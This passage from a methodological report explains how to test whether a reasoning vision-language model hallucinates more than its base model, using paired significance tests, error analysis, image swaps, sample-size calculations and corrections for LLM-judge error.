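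To validate this framework, two annotators who didn't know the scores read the replies to 150 image-question pairs. LAD separated replies that mentioned a problem with the black image from those that didn't, with an AUROC of 88.5%. VNS separated answers that changed or disappeared from those that stayed the same, with an AUROC of 74.9%. However, the annotators were labelling responses to a missing image, not false statements about a real one. With real images, the scores barely predicted whether an answer was correct (AUROC of 49% to 56%), and nobody has tested whether they predict hallucinations in the chain.

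Accuracy barely changed when an attempt to fix the problem made it worse. Hong and Quan trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to prefer its replies to real images over its replies to black ones in cases labelled as visual sycophancy. Accuracy fell by only one point, from 72.1% to 71.1%, but the share of made-up answers about black images rose from 45.8% to 99.7%. They suggest that the model memorised the preferred text. The old labelling rule may also explain the rise. On the test questions, about 65% of the cases it labelled as sycophancy for this model were refusals. If the training data were similar, much of the training taught the model not to refuse.

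Researchers outside the companies can rarely run any of these tests on closed models. Hong and Quan excluded such models because their scores need the probability of every possible next token at each step. Tests that use attention weights or hidden states need access to the model itself. Outsiders studying the leading commercial models mostly have to rely on editing the inputs and checking the written text.

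## How should a fall in accuracy be investigated?

Suppose a hypothetical base model answers 64% of 500 perception items correctly and its reasoning version answers 58%. To find out whether the reasoning version hallucinates more, a researcher has to check that the fall isn't due to chance, find out what went wrong on the items that only the base model answered correctly, and then compare the two models' statements on all 500 items. The easier checks come first because they can make the harder ones unnecessary.

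### Is the fall more than chance?

Both models answered the same questions, so we can pair their results item by item:

| | Reasoning version right | Reasoning version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Base model right** | 250 | 70 | 320 |
| **Base model wrong** | 40 | 140 | 180 |
| **Total** | 290 | 210 | 500 |

The reasoning version lost 70 items and gained 40, a net loss of 30, or six points. If the two models were equally good, each changed item would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

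(70 − 40)² / (70 + 40) = 900 / 110 = 8.2

Two equally good models would produce a value this high only about 0.4% of the time. The formula leaves out the other 390 items because items on which the models agree carry no information about a difference, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains. When few items change, the formula gives too low a probability. In an example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) with eight gains and one loss, the formula gives 2% and an exact calculation gives 3.9%.

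Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference on each question instead of comparing two averages. If we treat the two sets of scores as independent, the 95% interval for the fall is 0 to 12 points, which just includes zero. Analysing the differences by question narrows it to 1.9 to 10.1 points.

Many papers report only the two accuracies. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a rule of thumb for these cases, based on a very large number of model pairs. The standard error of the paired difference is usually close to √(A(1 − A)/N), where A is one model's accuracy and N is the number of items. In our case this gives 2.1 points, the same as the full calculation, so a fall on 500 such items has to exceed about 4 points to be distinguishable from chance.

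The test can't identify the cause of the fall, and its result depends on several assumptions, including that the items are independent. If the benchmark has four questions about each of 125 photographs, it contains less information than 500 independent items would. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading benchmark.

A model's answers also vary from run to run. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) reran an unchanged language model, sometimes on different hardware or software, and between 1.3% and 2.8% of its item scores flipped. They cite earlier work in which reasoning models' accuracy moved by as much as 9% for similar reasons. Wang found that this noise is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so it helps to run each model several times. In one of Miller's examples, collecting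 ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference on 198 questions from 13.2 points to 7.5. Comparing two runs of the same model, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does, shows how large an apparent fall can be when nothing has changed.

The researcher may also have tried many benchmarks and reported only the worst result. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing models, reanalysed a public set of results and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. If our benchmark had the largest fall of twenty, a simple correction would lower the significance threshold from 5% to 0.25%, and a p-value of 0.4% would not pass.

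### The 70 lost items

The next step is to read the 70 replies that went from right to wrong. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI evaluators, recommends reading failed transcripts because average scores can hide formatting errors and refusals. Suppose the 70 replies divide like this:

| What the reasoning version did | Items |
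|---|---|
| Gave no readable answer, or ran out of tokens | 12 |
| Declined to answer | 10 |
| Described the image correctly but reasoned badly | 21 |
| Made a statement that the image does not support | 27 |

Checking for readable answers takes only a script and some reading, and it rules out the possibility that the scoring program failed or the model never finished. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026), for example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B repeated a meaningless token on 333 of 500 POPE questions, and Qwen3-VL-8B did so on 141. Marking those replies wrong would have limited the first model to 33% accuracy, well below guessing. The paper excludes them, which is better, but a comparison between two models should then use only the items that both answered.

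Unreadable answers can lower a reasoning model's accuracy without affecting the other models in a comparison. In *Benchmarking and Mechanistic Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Cross-Depiction Assembly Instruction Alignment* (2026), most models always gave a readable answer, but GLM-4.1V-9B failed to do so 2% to 5% of the time because of how it formatted its thinking. The benchmark counted those replies as incorrect.

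If all 12 unreadable replies in our case prove correct after the researcher repairs the scorer or raises the token limit, the losses drop to 58. McNemar's statistic becomes (58 − 40)² / 98 = 3.3. Two equally accurate models would produce a value at least that large about 7% of the time, so the fall could well be chance. The researcher has to make the same changes for the base model, because some of the 40 gains may be items where the scorer couldn't read the base model's answer.

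Counting abstentions takes almost as little work and can rule out caution as an explanation. A keyword search finds the obvious abstentions, but someone should read the remaining replies. In *EncQA* (2025), most of ChartGemma's unreadable replies were refusals, while Molmo-7B-D ran out of tokens as it tried to reason. Some benchmarks, such as *VISTA-Bench* (2026), mark both refusals and cut-off replies as incorrect.

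That leaves 48 definite wrong answers. A judge or a person has to check each perception step against the image to rule out the answers caused by faulty inference, which make up 21 of the 48 here.

*Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models* (2026) offers a second way to examine those 21. The model extracts the relevant facts from the image and, separately, solves the problem from a correct written version of those facts, without the image. If it succeeds at both but still gets the original question wrong, the paper calls this a composition failure. Overall accuracies can't show how common these failures are. If a model extracts the facts correctly for 80% of questions, solves 90% from text and answers 60% directly, composition failures could make up anywhere from 10% to 40% of the questions. To count them, the researcher has to compare the three results for each question.

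### The other 430 items

The net loss of 30 items is 70 losses minus 40 gains, and nobody has examined the gains yet. Dividing the 27 unsupported statements by 30 therefore doesn't show that hallucination caused nine tenths of the fall. The researcher also picked these 70 items because the reasoning version did worse on them, so new hallucinations were most likely to turn up there.

On the 40 gains, the reasoning version may have avoided a hallucination that the base model made. On the items that both models got right, either model may have made a false statement on the way to the correct answer. Both may also have hallucinated on the items they got wrong, or neither. Here are two possible results for the full set, each with the same 27 cases among the lost items:

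| Items | Base model: responses with a hallucination | Reasoning version, first possibility | Reasoning version, second possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right → wrong (70) | 5 | 27 | 27 |
| Wrong → right (40) | 24 | 4 | 8 |
| Both wrong (140) | 56 | 39 | 60 |
| Both right (250) | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| **All (500)** | **100 (20%)** | **85 (17%)** | **125 (25%)** |

Hallucination falls by three points under the first possibility and rises by five under the second. To tell which is true, the researcher needs labels for both models' responses to all 500 items, or to a random sample of them. The researcher should also report the share of statements that are false.

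### Changing the images

The checks so far reuse replies the researcher already has. Swapping images requires running both models again on new images with known answers.

To test whether the base model was ahead because it guessed well, the researcher can replace the image in each lost item with one that has a different correct answer. Suppose the base model repeats its old answer for 25 of the 70 items. Those 25 correct answers probably depended little on the relevant visual detail, so losing them is weak evidence that the reasoning version sees less. The same test on the 40 gains shows whether the reasoning version guessed well there.

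Paired edits take the most work, because a person has to check every edited picture. They rule out the possibility that an answer changed because of some other difference between two images. For the 27 items with unsupported statements, the researcher can also use them to distinguish errors where the model relied on prior expectations from ordinary misreadings. To limit the work, the researcher could edit only those 27 images and a similar number from items whose results did not change, and make an irrelevant edit to each as a control.

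Detectors that use signals from inside the model are not yet good enough to replace any of these steps. Uppaal and colleagues tested three of them on ThinkLite-VL. The detectors' F1 scores for finding unfaithful reasoning steps were between 9 and 25 out of 100.

### How many items are enough?

Suppose the researcher wants to detect a rise in the hallucination rate from 20% to 25%. In its simplest form, Miller's formula for the number of items is

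n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d²

where d is the change to detect, here 0.05. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real change at 80%. V is the variance of the difference between the two models' labels, which equals the share of items where the labels differ, minus d².

| Items where only one model hallucinates | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 15% | about 460 |
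| 20% | about 620 |
| 35% (the models' hallucinations are unrelated) | about 1,090 |

The sample size needed to detect a change in hallucination depends on both the size of the change and how often the two models' results differ, as Kübler and colleagues point out for accuracy. If the results differ on 20% of items, we would detect a real five-point rise with our 500 items about 71% of the time, so a finding of "no significant change" would be poor evidence that hallucination stayed the same.

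*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. The same distinction applies to hallucination rates. The sample sizes above are for claims about the wider set, and a claim about only these 500 items would be less uncertain.

### When the judge makes mistakes

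These calculations assume correct labels. Suppose instead that the judge catches 80% of the responses that contain a hallucination (its sensitivity, s) and wrongly flags 10% of the others (its false-alarm rate, f). If the true rate is h, the judge reports

h × s + (1 − h) × f

A true rate of 20% is measured as 24%, and a true rate of 25% as 27.5%, so the rise measured using the judge is 3.5 points instead of 5. If the hallucinations are unrelated, detecting this smaller rise takes about 2,450 items instead of 1,090.

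Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend an old correction from medical screening, which solves the equation for h:

h = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

For the base model this gives (0.24 − 0.10) / 0.70, or 20%. To estimate s and f, people have to label a sample of responses, including some that the judge did not flag, to find the hallucinations it missed.

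The size of that sample limits how precise the correction can be. If people label 200 randomly chosen responses from one model, the corrected rate has a 95% margin of error of about 6.4 points, even if the judge labels an unlimited number of others. The human labels alone would give a margin of about 5.5 points. With a judge this weak and only 500 items, it would be better to have people label all 1,000 responses.

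The problem is worse if the judge's error rates differ between the two models. Suppose both models hallucinate in 20% of responses, but the judge wrongly flags 16% of the reasoning version's clean responses because longer chains offer more chances for a false alarm. The measured rates are then 24% for the base model and 28.8% for the reasoning version, a false rise of 4.8 points. If the researcher corrects both rates using the base model's s and f, the false rise grows to 6.9 points.

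*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this with two text models answering biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and its raw labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Applying one correction to both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Correcting each model separately gave an interval more than 100 points wide.

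Another method, PPI++, did better. It starts from the rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's rates for all responses and for the sample. If the judge is poor, the fraction shrinks and the estimate relies mostly on the human labels. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, though by about 14 points instead of 4.8. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity (1 − f) for each model, and making a weaker claim if these differ between models. For our researcher, this means auditing responses from both models, preferably with annotators who don't know which model wrote each response or whether its answer was right.

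### The diagnostics compared

| Diagnostic | What it measures | What it misses | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired accuracy | Which answers changed between right and wrong | The cause of each change, and false statements before a correct answer | Both models' answers to the same items |
| Answer parsing | Missing and unreadable answers | Errors in readable answers | Full replies |
| Abstention count | How often the model declines | Whether declining was justified, unless some questions are unanswerable | Full replies |
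| Step checks | False statements about the image | Whether a statement depended on the image or affected the answer | Written chains, images, a judge and human labels |
| Boxes, crops and masks | Whether the model finds the right region | False statements about the right region | Location output and correct regions |
| Grey or missing image | How much accuracy depends on having the image | Invented details before a correct answer | New runs |
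| Random image swap | How accuracy and answers change with another image | Whether each answer should have changed, and whether statements are true | New runs |
| Swap with a known answer | Whether answers follow the fact in question | Other differences between the images | New runs and labelled images |
| Paired edits | Whether answers follow one detail, and how often errors match the prior | Errors unrelated to the edited detail | New runs and checked edits |
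| Internal signals | How attention, probabilities or hidden states respond to the image | False statements that depend on the image | Model weights or token probabilities |
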